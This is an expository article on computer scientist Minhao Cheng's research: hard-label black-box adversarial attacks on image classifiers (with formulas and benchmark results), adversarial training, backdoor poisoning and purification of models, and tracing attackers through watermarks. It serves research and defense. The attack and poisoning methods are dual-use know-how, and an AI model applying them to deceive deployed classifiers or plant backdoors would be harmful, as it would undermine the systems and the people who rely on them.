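# Minhao Cheng: career and research in machine learning security

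## Education, posts and collaborators

Minhao Cheng is a computer scientist who works on machine learning security, which covers how attackers can deliberately make trained models fail and how the models' owners can prevent these failures or trace them afterwards. Cheng is an assistant professor in the College of Information Sciences and Technology at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State). The Penn State faculty profile, *Minhao Cheng*, lists machine learning and trustworthy machine learning as areas of expertise. The announcement of the appointment, *College of Information Sciences and Technology welcomes six new faculty members* (2024), mentions a focus on "automated, efficient and trustworthy machine learning systems". Somewhat more than half of Cheng's publications fall under "trustworthy" and deal with attacks, defenses and the safety of models. Most of the others concern either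 software that designs neural networks automatically or more efficient ways to train them.

### Attacks on machine learning models

Much of this research starts from a weakness of classifiers, models that assign an input such as a photograph one label from a fixed list. A small change to the input can make the model assign the wrong label. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, write a classifier as a function f that maps an input to one of K labels. An adversarial example is an input x close to an original input x₀ such that f(x) ≠ f(x₀). For example, a model may label a photograph of a cat as a truck after pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. The size of the change is the distortion, which Cheng's papers usually measure as the Euclidean (L2) distance between the two inputs. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a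 targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance.

How hard this is depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights, as anyone does who has downloaded an open-weight model. That makes back-propagation possible, the procedure that developers use in training to compute how a model's output responds to small changes in its internal numbers. The attacker applies it to the input instead and obtains a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel. Cheng and colleagues give the usual recipe as minimizing

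Dis(x, x₀) + c · L(Z(x))

The first term is the distortion. Z(x) is the list of the model's raw scores for the K labels, from which it picks the highest. L measures how far the attack still is from success, and the constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. For an untargeted attack, L is the score of the original label minus the best score of any other label, so it turns negative once another label scores higher. L cannot fall below −κ, so the attack gains nothing by widening that gap beyond κ.

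A score-based black-box attacker cannot see inside the model but receives a probability for each label, such as "cat 92%, dog 5%" from an image-recognition service. Small changes to the picture shift these probabilities, so the attacker can still compute L and can estimate a gradient from many queries (inputs submitted to the model).

In a hard-label black-box attack, the attacker sees only the final label, such as "allowed" or "blocked" from an upload filter. L then becomes a step function that is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. The attacker therefore usually can't learn which direction to move by making a small change to the input. Cheng and colleagues considered this setting more realistic because many deployed systems don't give users probabilities. Most of the attacks in Cheng's doctoral research were attempts to make this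 setting tractable.

An attacker who can only submit queries may train a substitute model that imitates the target, attack the substitute with white-box methods, and hope the result also fools the target. Cheng and colleagues noted that these transfer attacks had usually needed much larger distortion and had low success rates.

Adversarial examples don't change the model, but other attacks tamper with it before anyone uses it. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022), a primer on the field, sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment. A backdoor is hidden behavior, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, someone who supplies training pictures for a driving system could paste a small yellow square onto some stop signs and label them as speed limit signs. The finished model would then read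 ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any with the square.

Defenders use watermarks, which are hidden but detectable signals in a model or its output that show where the output came from. For example, an image generator can add a faint pattern to each picture so that its operator can later tell which account produced it.

### Education and posts

Cheng received a bachelor's degree from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in 2015 and a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2021, both in computer science. Cheng began the doctorate at the University of California, Davis, which Cheng and the last author, Cho-Jui Hsieh, both listed as their affiliation on the hard-label paper of July 2018. Hsieh, a specialist in optimization for machine learning, had been an assistant professor at Davis for three years and moved to UCLA in fall 2018,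 according to a biography from the supercomputing conference SC19. Cheng listed UCLA on the follow-up paper of September 2019, and so seems to have moved with Hsieh, in fall 2018 or within the following year.

Hsieh was probably Cheng's formal adviser, though this is an inference. ML Anthology's index page *Cheng, Minhao* lists 40 papers from machine learning conferences and journals, and Hsieh co-wrote all eleven from 2018 to 2021.

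The earliest paper from this collaboration listed on Cheng's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, dates from 2017 and concerns dimension reduction, the compression of data into fewer variables. Papers on ranking and on optimization across several machines followed in 2018. The collaboration turned to security in December 2017 with a preprint on a defense that adds randomness to a neural network, and by the summer of 2018 Cheng had posted two papers on attacks. These reflect the background in optimization, since the 2018 hard-label paper treats an attack as a function to minimize and proves how fast the method converges. Cheng's dissertation, *On the Robustness of Neural Network*, collects the attacks and defenses from these years.

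While still at UCLA, Cheng gave an online seminar, "Towards Automated and Trustworthy Machine Learning", to the computer science department of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) (*CSE Online Seminar*). The spring 2022 issue of *In Focus*, the magazine of HKUST's engineering school, lists Cheng under "New appointments" as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering, but gives no start date. In the same issue, the outgoing dean refers to a move in April 2022 as still to come, so Cheng was probably appointed between completing a doctorate in 2021 and the first months of 2022.

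Penn State reported in 2024 that Cheng had joined the university in January of that year, after about two years in Hong Kong.

### Hsieh and Chen

Hsieh remained a regular co-author after Cheng left UCLA. He co-wrote 12 of Cheng's 29 entries in ML Anthology from 2022 onward, on topics from federated learning (in which many devices train one shared model without pooling their data) to image generators and language models. According to the SC19 biography, Hsieh's interests include the size, speed and robustness of models, which partly explains why Cheng's list mixes security papers with papers on efficient training. Inderjit Dhillon, with whom Hsieh studied at the University of Texas at Austin, is also a co-author of Cheng's main paper on adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them.

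Cheng's collaboration with Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York, is smaller and deals only with security. It produced six papers, all published at artificial intelligence or machine learning conferences.

| Joint paper with Chen | First version | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seq2Sick* | March 2018 | AAAI 2020 | Adversarial examples for models that turn one text into another, such as translation systems |
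| *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* | July 2018 | ICLR 2019 | An attack that needs only the predicted label |
| *Sign-OPT* | September 2019 | ICLR 2020 | A hard-label attack that needs fewer queries |
| *CAT: Customized Adversarial Training* | February 2020 | IJCAI 2022 | A variant of adversarial training |
| *Self-Progressing Robust Training* | December 2020 | AAAI 2021 | Training for robustness without reference to a particular attack |
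| *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* | 2022, as a workshop paper by Cheng and Rui Min | ICML 2023 | Tracing an attack to its source |

Cheng is the first author of all six papers. Hsieh co-authored the first five but not the last, which Cheng wrote at HKUST with Chen and two junior researchers. In order, the papers follow the general course of Cheng's security research, from attacks to training against them and then to identifying who carried them out.

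### Students

Rui Min is a frequent co-author on Cheng's papers from HKUST onward. Min has been a graduate student there since 2023, supervised jointly by Cheng and Yi R. (May) Fung. Min and Cheng first worked together before Min enrolled, on a short version of the ICML paper on tracing for a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety. Min later led papers with Cheng on removing backdoors, the weaknesses of such removal, watermarks for image generators, and the manipulation of a public ranking of chatbots. Min had been an intern at Sea AI Lab since May 2024, and the two hosts of the internship co-wrote the ranking paper.

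Zeyu Qin, in *About Me*, names Cheng and Nevin L. Zhang as doctoral advisers from August 2022. A 2021 paper by Qin and others had used random noise to defend models against query-based attacks, the kind Cheng studied as a doctoral student. At HKUST, Qin and Min shared first authorship of the two papers on backdoor removal. Qin describes a broad interest in AI safety, interpretability and alignment, with a focus on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of drawing out what a model has internally represented. This agenda is wider than any Cheng states in the Penn State profile or announcement.

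Kuan Li, a doctoral student of Cheng and Shuai Wang, came to HKUST from the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An early joint paper, at ICLR 2024, was about attacks on graph neural networks, which are models for data made up of linked items. Li's former supervisor, Xiang Ao, was a co-author. Li has since turned to agents, language models that use outside tools to complete a task. *WebSailor-V2*, the latest paper in the ML Anthology list, is about training web agents. It appeared at ICLR 2026 with 21 authors, Li first and Cheng second to last.

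All three students have a second supervisor, and at least Min and Li stayed at HKUST under joint supervision after Cheng left for Pennsylvania. Much of the work Cheng has published since 2024 therefore comes from a group whose students are in Hong Kong.

### Architecture search and efficient training

Cheng's most decorated paper is about neural architecture search rather than security. This technique uses an algorithm to choose the structure of a neural network, which engineers otherwise design by hand. Training every candidate separately would take too much computation, so a popular method, DARTS (differentiable architecture search), trains one large "supernet" that contains all the candidate operations. At each connection, the supernet mixes the candidates' outputs using weights that are learned along with its other parameters. When training ends, DARTS keeps only the operation with the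 largest weight at each connection. The resulting networks often perform poorly, and researchers had tended to blame the training of the supernet.

*Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021), by Ruochen Wang, Cheng, Xiangning Chen, Xiaocheng Tang and Hsieh, attributes much of the failure of DARTS to how it makes the final choice of operations. They found that a large weight does not reliably mean that an operation contributes much to the supernet's accuracy. They proposed removing each candidate from a connection in turn, measuring how far the supernet's accuracy falls, and keeping the one whose removal lowers it most. This change alone greatly reduced several of the known failures of DARTS. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2021, according to the program chairs' announcement, reposted by VinAI, and UCLA's page on Hsieh. Cheng's Penn State profile lists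 neither this award nor any grant.

Wang, Hsieh and Cheng continued to automate design choices, with two more papers on architecture search in 2021, one on the automatic search for optimizers (the update rules used in training) in 2022, and one on the automatic construction of prompts for language models in 2024. In a separate series, Cheng works with Yong Liu, Yang You and Hsieh on making training faster or less resource-intensive. In a 2022 paper, they apply adversarial learning from the security work to large-batch training, in which a model processes many examples per step. *Sparse MeZO* (2025) fine-tunes language models with another technique found in the security work, zeroth-order optimization, which minimizes a function using only its values and not its gradient. Hard-label attackers use it because they have no access to the gradient. In fine-tuning the gradient is available, but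 the method saves memory by avoiding the back-propagation needed to compute it.

### Public statements

Cheng's fullest general statement about the field is the abstract of a November 2024 talk, Penn State's *IST Research Talk* (2024). Cheng argues that defenders should prepare to investigate breaches as well as try to prevent them, and mentions that tracing AI-generated content could help regulators. In the abstract, Cheng focuses on attackers who exploit a model and takes no position on wider risks from advanced AI, such as a loss of human control.

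## Doctoral research: attacks that see only a model's decision, and training against attacks

Cheng's dissertation, *On the Robustness of Neural Network*, has one part on attacks and one on defenses. The part on attacks focuses on the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the model's decision. It covers images and discrete data such as text, where an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. The part on defenses starts with adversarial training, which prepares a model for a particular kind of attack, then covers a method that uses no attack during training.

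### The 2018 attack

A small change to an image rarely changes its label, so a gradient estimated from labels alone is usually zero. Without a useful gradient, an attacker has to search blindly through combinations of changes to the about 150,000 pixel values in a typical ImageNet photograph.

Boundary Attack, published by Wieland Brendel and others in 2017, was the main method for attacking a model when only its decision is visible. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary toward the original image. It needs many queries and is not guaranteed to converge.

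Cheng and colleagues instead searched for the best direction in which to leave the original image x₀. For an untargeted attack, they defined

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀

where θ is a direction in the space of pixel values and y₀ is the original label. In words, g(θ) is the distance from x₀ to the decision boundary in direction θ. It is also the distortion of the adversarial example found there, so the attacker looks for the θ that makes g smallest. In a targeted attack, the label at the end point must equal the attacker's chosen label.

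The label jumps at the boundary, but the distance to the boundary usually changes gradually as the direction turns. The distance does jump if a slight turn makes the ray miss a bulge in the boundary.

The attacker measures g with queries alone. For the first direction, the attack tests points at regular intervals until the label changes, then finds the crossing point by binary search, halving the interval each time. Later directions differ only slightly from earlier ones, so the search starts at the previous distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points, then uses binary search again.

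Once the attacker can compute g, zeroth-order optimization can minimize it. The attack picks a random direction u and estimates the gradient as

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

with β = 0.005. It averages this over 20 random directions, then moves θ the opposite way.

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 100 random images from each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). On MNIST, it got the average distortion down to 1.05 with about 52,000 queries per image, compared with 1.11 after 143,000 queries for Boundary Attack. On ImageNet, it reached 3.11 with 237,000 queries, and Boundary Attack reached 3.77 with 261,000; a white-box attack reached 1.94.

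The new method had mixed results in targeted attacks. On MNIST, it needed less than a quarter of Boundary Attack's queries to reach a similar distortion. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had about the same distortion up to 60,000 queries, but Boundary Attack's was lower after that. At around 141,000 queries, it was 0.221, compared with 0.237 for the new method.

The attack also works on models that have no useful gradient even for someone with full access to them, such as gradient-boosted decision trees. These models, which are common in industry, classify an input through a series of yes-or-no thresholds. On a tree model that classified MNIST digits with 98% accuracy, the attack reached an average distortion of 0.56 in about 12,000 queries. Cheng and colleagues described this as the first demonstration that such models are vulnerable.

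### Sign-OPT

The 2018 attack uses most of its queries to measure g precisely. In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) noticed that the attacker only needs to know whether a new direction is better or worse than the current one, which takes a single query to determine.

Suppose an input has only two values and lies at (0, 0), and the label changes once the first value, x₁, reaches 1. In direction θ = (1, 1), the ray crosses the boundary at (1, 1), so the distance g to the boundary is √2, or about 1.414. To test the direction (1, 0.9), the attacker travels the same distance along it and submits that point. There x₁ ≈ 1.051, so the label has changed. The attacker learns from this one query that the boundary is closer in this direction than in direction (1, 1).

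The new distance is 1.345. The 2018 search would take about 19 queries to find it to within 0.00001: one at the old distance, five moving inward by 1% at a time, and 13 for the binary search.

Sign-OPT runs this test on Q random directions u₁, …, u_Q and combines the answers:

ĝ = (1/Q) · Σ sign(g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ)) · u_q

The sign is +1 if the label at the old distance is unchanged, which means the boundary is farther away, and −1 if it has changed. The attack then moves θ against ĝ and measures g in full only after the move. Cheng and colleagues used Q = 200, so one gradient estimate takes 200 queries. At the rate in the example, the 2018 attack would need about 380 queries to measure 20 directions. Sign-OPT's estimate is somewhat less accurate because a direction that shortens the distance a lot counts the same as one that barely shortens it.

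The tests again used 100 images per dataset. On ImageNet, with the widely used network ResNet-50 as the target, average distortion fell as follows:

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| 2018 attack | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Guessing Smart | 16.69 | 13.27 | 12.88 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

The table in the paper calls these figures averages, but the text describes the result at 30,000 queries as a median. Guessing Smart is a version of Boundary Attack that favors more promising random steps. Cheng and colleagues switched off its use of a substitute model to keep the comparison fair. Guessing Smart was ahead at 4,000 queries but hardly improved after that. With 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT did better than the white-box attack in the same table, which reached 1.51. So a service that hides its probabilities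 gains little protection against an attacker who can make that many queries.

Both papers prove convergence assuming that g is smooth. For the 2018 attack, Cheng and colleagues assumed that the gradient of g changes at a bounded rate and that each measurement of g is accurate enough. Under these assumptions, the attack needs at most on the order of d/δ² steps to reduce the gradient's typical size to δ, where d is the number of input values. When the gradient is small, slight changes of direction no longer help much, but a quite different direction may still give a shorter route. Decision trees fit the smoothness assumption poorly because their boundaries have corners.

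For Sign-OPT, the authors also assumed that the gradient is bounded and that the noise in its estimates is symmetric with a single peak. After T steps, the expected size of the gradient is then at most on the order of

√d/√T + d/√Q

The second term doesn't shrink as the attack goes on. For an image with 150,000 values and Q = 200, it is above 10,000 before any constants, so the bound is of little practical use to an attacker, and the experiments are better evidence.

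### HopSkipJumpAttack and later methods

Sign-OPT's closest rival was HopSkipJumpAttack, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright had posted a few months earlier. It improves on Boundary Attack by querying points around its current position on the boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces. In an appendix to the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that they used a comparable number of queries. HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at the start, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a lower distortion. The paper's main claim, a five- to tenfold reduction in queries, therefore doesn't apply to the comparison with HopSkipJumpAttack.

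Outside tests haven't settled which is better. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, ran both on 1,000 images per dataset. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack had the lower average distortion on all four ImageNet models, with 4.02 against 6.05 on ResNet-101. Sign-OPT was lower on three of the four CIFAR-10 models, once by a hair. On the ImageNet model Inception-v4, HopSkipJumpAttack led by 8.91 to 9.26. But Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, found Sign-OPT well ahead on the same architecture, by 8.79 to 11.65. (The Cheng among these authors is Shuyu Cheng.)

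Later researchers have kept the 2018 formulation and improved different parts of the search. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) credits the 2018 attack with pioneering this formulation. RayS (2020) replaces gradient estimates with a search that flips the sign of whole blocks of pixel changes and keeps the flips that bring the decision boundary closer. It works only for untargeted attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel.

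Other work tries to recover the accuracy that Sign-OPT loses. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds gradients from substitute models to the random directions. Xu and colleagues added momentum, carrying over part of the previous movement and estimating the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction. They proved a faster convergence rate than Sign-OPT's, on the order of 1/T² instead of (ln T)/T, if g is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped).

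In their untargeted tests on the image model Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT had an average distortion of 9.90 after 10,000 queries. Adding momentum lowered this to 7.21, and adding two substitute models as well lowered it to 3.23. On Inception-v4, momentum alone did slightly worse than Sign-OPT, with a distortion of 9.30 against 8.79. Much of the improvement in untargeted attacks therefore comes from the substitute models, which an attacker must first obtain.

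Targeted attacks have the further problem that most directions never reach the chosen label. Sign-OPT gets around this by starting in the direction of real images of the target class, which the attacker must have. *GuidedRay* (2026) focuses on this first step of finding a direction that leads to the target label.

### Customized Adversarial Training

In the other half of the dissertation, Cheng tries to make the model itself harder to fool. Standard adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and others gave it in 2018, chooses the model's weights w to solve

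min over w of the average over i of [ max over x′ within ε of xᵢ of ℓ(f_w(x′), yᵢ) ]

For each training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, an attack searches for the altered image x′ with the highest loss ℓ, and the model then learns to label that image correctly. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the gradient without changing any pixel value by more than ε. This limit is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

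Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, argued against using the same ε for every image. They illustrated this with two groups of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with ε = 1 finds a good line. With ε = 4, no line can keep every point far enough away, so training leaves some points unprotected and places the boundary badly.

CAT (Customized Adversarial Training) therefore gives each image its own limit εᵢ, which starts at zero. Whenever the model withstands an attack slightly stronger than the current limit, εᵢ rises by 0.005, up to a maximum of 8/255. If the attack succeeds, the 2020 version leaves the limit unchanged, while the version published in 2022 resets it to zero.

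CAT also makes the training label less certain as εᵢ grows, because an image moved close to the boundary between two classes shouldn't still be labeled as 100% one class. At the maximum εᵢ, about 69% of the label stays on the true class, and the method spreads the other 31% randomly over all ten classes.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. Cheng and colleagues reported these results on CIFAR-10 in 2022, for a smaller network (VGG-16) and a larger one (Wide ResNet):

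| Training method | Network | No attack | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | VGG-16 | 80.32% | 36.12% | 36.8% |
| TRADES | VGG-16 | 84.85% | 37.95% | 38.94% |
| CAT | VGG-16 | 85.44% | 75.17% | 50.08% |
| Adversarial training | Wide ResNet | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | Wide ResNet | 84.22% | 56.40% | 51.98% |
| CAT | Wide ResNet | 89.61% | 73.16% | 71.67% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on normal images against accuracy on attacked ones. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, optimizes the gap between the model's raw scores, while PGD normally optimizes a loss computed from the model's probabilities. The VGG-16 figures come from a demanding test that used 1,000 steps and 20 random starting points per image.

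CAT does best in every row, but its VGG-16 result drops by 25 percentage points when the attack changes from PGD to C&W, while the other methods hardly change. Robustness should be judged by the strongest attack, so the fair figure for this network is about 50%. The 2020 version notes that models trained with softened labels tend to do better against PGD than against C&W. It adds a loss term based on raw scores to counter this, and that term probably explains the much smaller gap on Wide ResNet.

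The introductions to both versions also combine results from different models. They cite 93.48% accuracy without an attack, 73% under PGD and 71% under C&W. In the 2020 results, the model with 93.48% accuracy without an attack reached only 61.88% under C&W, and the model that reached 71.67% under C&W had 89.61% without an attack. Even 61.88% was higher than the best competing result in the comparison, 56.80%.

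The authors ran all of these tests themselves. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) applies CAT to models that identify types of radio signal, which shows interest in the method but doesn't retest the image results.

### Self-Progressing Robust Training

Adversarial training is slow because it repeatedly runs an attack on every training image. *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPROUT, a method that runs no attacks during training. Cheng developed it as an intern at IBM Research. SPROUT adds random noise to the images, blends pairs of images and their labels (a technique called Mixup), and softens the labels.

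The new part of SPROUT is the softening, in which it learns how to spread the label over the other classes. At each step, it adjusts the spread in the direction that raises the model's loss most, so the model trains on difficult labels instead of difficult images. This takes only one extra gradient computation per step. Ten passes through CIFAR-10 with Wide ResNet took about 2,700 seconds, compared with 14,200 for adversarial training and 1,400 for ordinary training.

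On the same network, with a limit of 0.03 (about 8/255), SPROUT had a robust accuracy of 66.23% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 56.23% for TRADES and 45.91% for adversarial training. Under a stronger version of the attack, with 100 steps and ten random starts, SPROUT's accuracy was 64.32% in the main results and 61.18% in the appendix, for what appears to be the same test. Both figures are higher than those of the other methods.

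Cheng and colleagues also tested the three parts separately on VGG-16. With the learned labels alone, accuracy was 29.64% under 20 steps of PGD but only 9.77% under 100 steps, so much of the labels' apparent benefit came from stopping the attack too early. Adding them to noise and Mixup did help, raising accuracy under 100 steps from 40.29% to 58.93%.

A defense can also look strong because it makes gradients uninformative, which hinders PGD without making the model harder to fool. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues tested models trained with CAT and SPROUT on 10,000 adversarial examples made for undefended models. Both resisted these examples better than they resisted direct attacks, so they did not show the most obvious sign of the problem. A hard-label attack such as Sign-OPT would be a more direct check because it uses no gradients from the model, but neither paper reports one.

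SPROUT did less well on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, it matched Free Adversarial Training, a faster form of adversarial training, at a limit of 0.005, where both scored about 51%. At 0.01 it scored 38.14%, compared with 42.29% for Free Adversarial Training, and at 0.02 it scored 18.52%, compared with 24.45%. Cheng and colleagues suggested that the settings, which they had carried over from a larger network, were not right for ResNet-50.

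## Backdoors, tracing and watermarks: security after a defense fails

In the November 2024 talk at Penn State, Cheng argued for investigating breaches, or digital forensics, because attackers often get past even widely used defenses. The abstract, Penn State's *Post-Hoc Security in Machine Learning Systems* (2024), gives the example of backdoor removal, after which a model that appears clean can quickly relearn its malicious behavior. The papers behind this argument date from 2023 to 2025, and the earliest backdoor paper among them proposed a defense that Cheng's group later broke.

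### Feature Shift Tuning

A company that downloads a backdoored model usually can't check the data it was trained on, but it can try purification, which means fine-tuning or pruning the model to remove the backdoor. The simplest version is to continue training on a small set of clean images, which may stop the model from responding to the trigger.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that ordinary fine-tuning works only if the attacker tampered with a lot of the training data. When 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, it removed most backdoors. At 1%, it did almost nothing against BadNet, an attack that pastes a small patch onto pictures. The attack success rate (the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label) was still 99.83%.

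To explain this, the authors looked at the two parts of a classifier. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer turns the features into a score for each label. At 10% poisoning, triggered images had features clearly different from those of ordinary images, so retraining the final layer was enough to separate them. At 1%, the features of the two groups overlapped. If the attacker's label is "airplane", a cat image with the trigger has nearly the same features as a real airplane image, and the final layer can't easily separate them.

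Feature Shift Tuning (FST) therefore forces the features to change. It replaces the final layer's weights with random ones and then trains the whole network on clean images to minimize

classification loss + α · ⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

w₀ is the final layer's original weights, w is its new weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the two point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The penalty pushes the new layer away from the old one, so the feature extractor must also change for the network to keep classifying clean images correctly. Fixing the length of w prevents training from lowering the penalty by making w larger. The defender can retrain the network this way without knowing the trigger.

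Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, FST cut the average attack success rate from 87.81% to 0.52%. Accuracy on clean images fell by one percentage point, to 93.07%. The average attack success rate was also below 1% on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign pictures, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy fell further on Tiny-ImageNet, from 85.22% to 79.67%.

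A rival method, Adversarial Neural Pruning (ANP), removes neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. It averaged 7.90% on CIFAR-10, but without one complete failure the average would be about 2.9%. FST's main advantage was consistency, since its worst result on CIFAR-10 was 3.07%.

### How purified models relearn a backdoor

A year later, the same four researchers and Nevin Zhang tested whether a low attack success rate means that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024), they took models purified with FST, ANP and three other methods and retrained them for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images. Nearly all of the images were clean. The backdoored ones numbered less than 1% of those used in the original attack, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning.

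Attack success rose again by about 85% on average for FST and 82% for ANP. Any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned images, so the researchers ran the same retraining on models that had never had one. Attack success stayed low in these models. It also stayed low after "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with correct labels. For exact purification on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the attack success rate rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%. The other purified models must therefore have kept some trace of the backdoor.

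An attacker can't usually retrain someone else's model, but companies often fine-tune purified models for their own tasks, and a few poisoned images could get into the fine-tuning data. The paper also shows that an attacker can sometimes reactivate a backdoor through queries alone.

To find out why exact purification holds up better, the authors mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the purified model, W₁:

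(1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

At t = 0 the mixture is the backdoored model, and at t = 1 it is the purified one. With the usual purification methods, the attack success rate rose above 20% once t fell below 0.5. With exact purification, it stayed low until t fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. The authors concluded that the usual methods leave the model too close to the backdoored one, so a little retraining is enough to bring the backdoor back.

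Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the model farther from W₀. At each training step, it makes a temporary copy of the current weights W and moves the copy a distance ρ back toward W₀. It computes the gradient at the copy and uses it to update W. The backdoor is more active in the copy, so training continues to correct the backdoor even when the current model looks clean.

PAM also needs images that contain the trigger. The defender doesn't have the real trigger, so PAM reconstructs an approximate one with an existing method, BTI, and trains on the resulting images with their correct labels. BTI was one of the five methods that failed the retraining test, so the improvement seems to come from PAM's extra step and not from the reconstructed images alone.

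The table shows averages over three or four attacks at 5% poisoning. The last column gives exact purification's result in the same retraining test.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before and after PAM | Attack success after PAM | PAM, after retraining | Exact purification, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.57% → 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.14% → 92.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.25% |
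| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.60% → 87.76% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.83% → 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.10% → 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% |

This is far better than the other methods' results, but PAM lowers accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and almost five on Tiny-ImageNet. Some individual results were also weaker than the averages. Against SSBA, an attack that gives each image its own trigger, the attack success rate after retraining was about 14% both on Tiny-ImageNet and for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

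A larger ρ makes the model more resistant to retraining but less accurate. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the authors used ρ = 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose ρ this way. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%. They also found that results changed little once ρ was above 0.3.

A wider review found that weak testing of backdoor defenses is common. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), examined 183 defenses, mostly from nine leading conferences. Over 73% were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset. Researchers rarely tested defenses against attackers who knew about them, or against clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. The reviewers then ran more than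 3,000 experiments on a selection of the defenses. Performance varied greatly with the setup and often dropped on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks.

The two papers by Cheng's group avoid some of these faults. Both include clean-label attacks, and the 2023 paper tests FST against an attack designed to keep clean and triggered images mixed together. However, neither uses the full ImageNet dataset, and both cover only image classifiers. Both methods lost the most accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which fits the reviewers' finding about harder data.

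### Tracing an attack to one copy of a model

When an attack succeeds, the adversarial example may be the only evidence. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, developed a way to trace it to the attacker. They considered a company that supplies copies of one model to many customers, one of whom uses a copy to prepare an attack. Because the copies are similar, the attack may work on the others too. For example, the owner of a self-driving car could use the car's copy of the model to design a sticker that makes other cars with the same software misread a road sign.

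*Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024) explains how the method works. (This Cheng is Yize Cheng, one of three HKUST students whose final-year project Minhao Cheng advised.) The method gives each copy a different watermark in the form of a random mask, a fixed set of pixels that the copy sets to zero in every input, both in training and in use. Changing one of these pixels has no effect on the copy's output, so an attack has no reason to change it much.

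The investigator subtracts the original image from the adversarial example to get the change δ at each pixel. For each customer j, the score is the average size of the change over that customer's masked pixels:

s_j = Σ (M_j · |δ|) / Σ M_j

M_j is 1 at the masked pixels and 0 elsewhere. The customer with the lowest score is the suspect. Suppose customer A's copy ignores pixels 1 and 2, customer B's ignores pixels 3 and 4, and the attack changed the four pixels by 0.001, 0.002, 0.030 and 0.040. A's score is 0.0015 and B's is 0.035, so A is the suspect. Cheng and colleagues also developed a version for use without the original image.

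Training a separate model for every customer would be expensive. According to Hu and colleagues, the 2023 paper showed that it is enough to fine-tune the first few layers for each customer and share the rest, with no real loss of accuracy.

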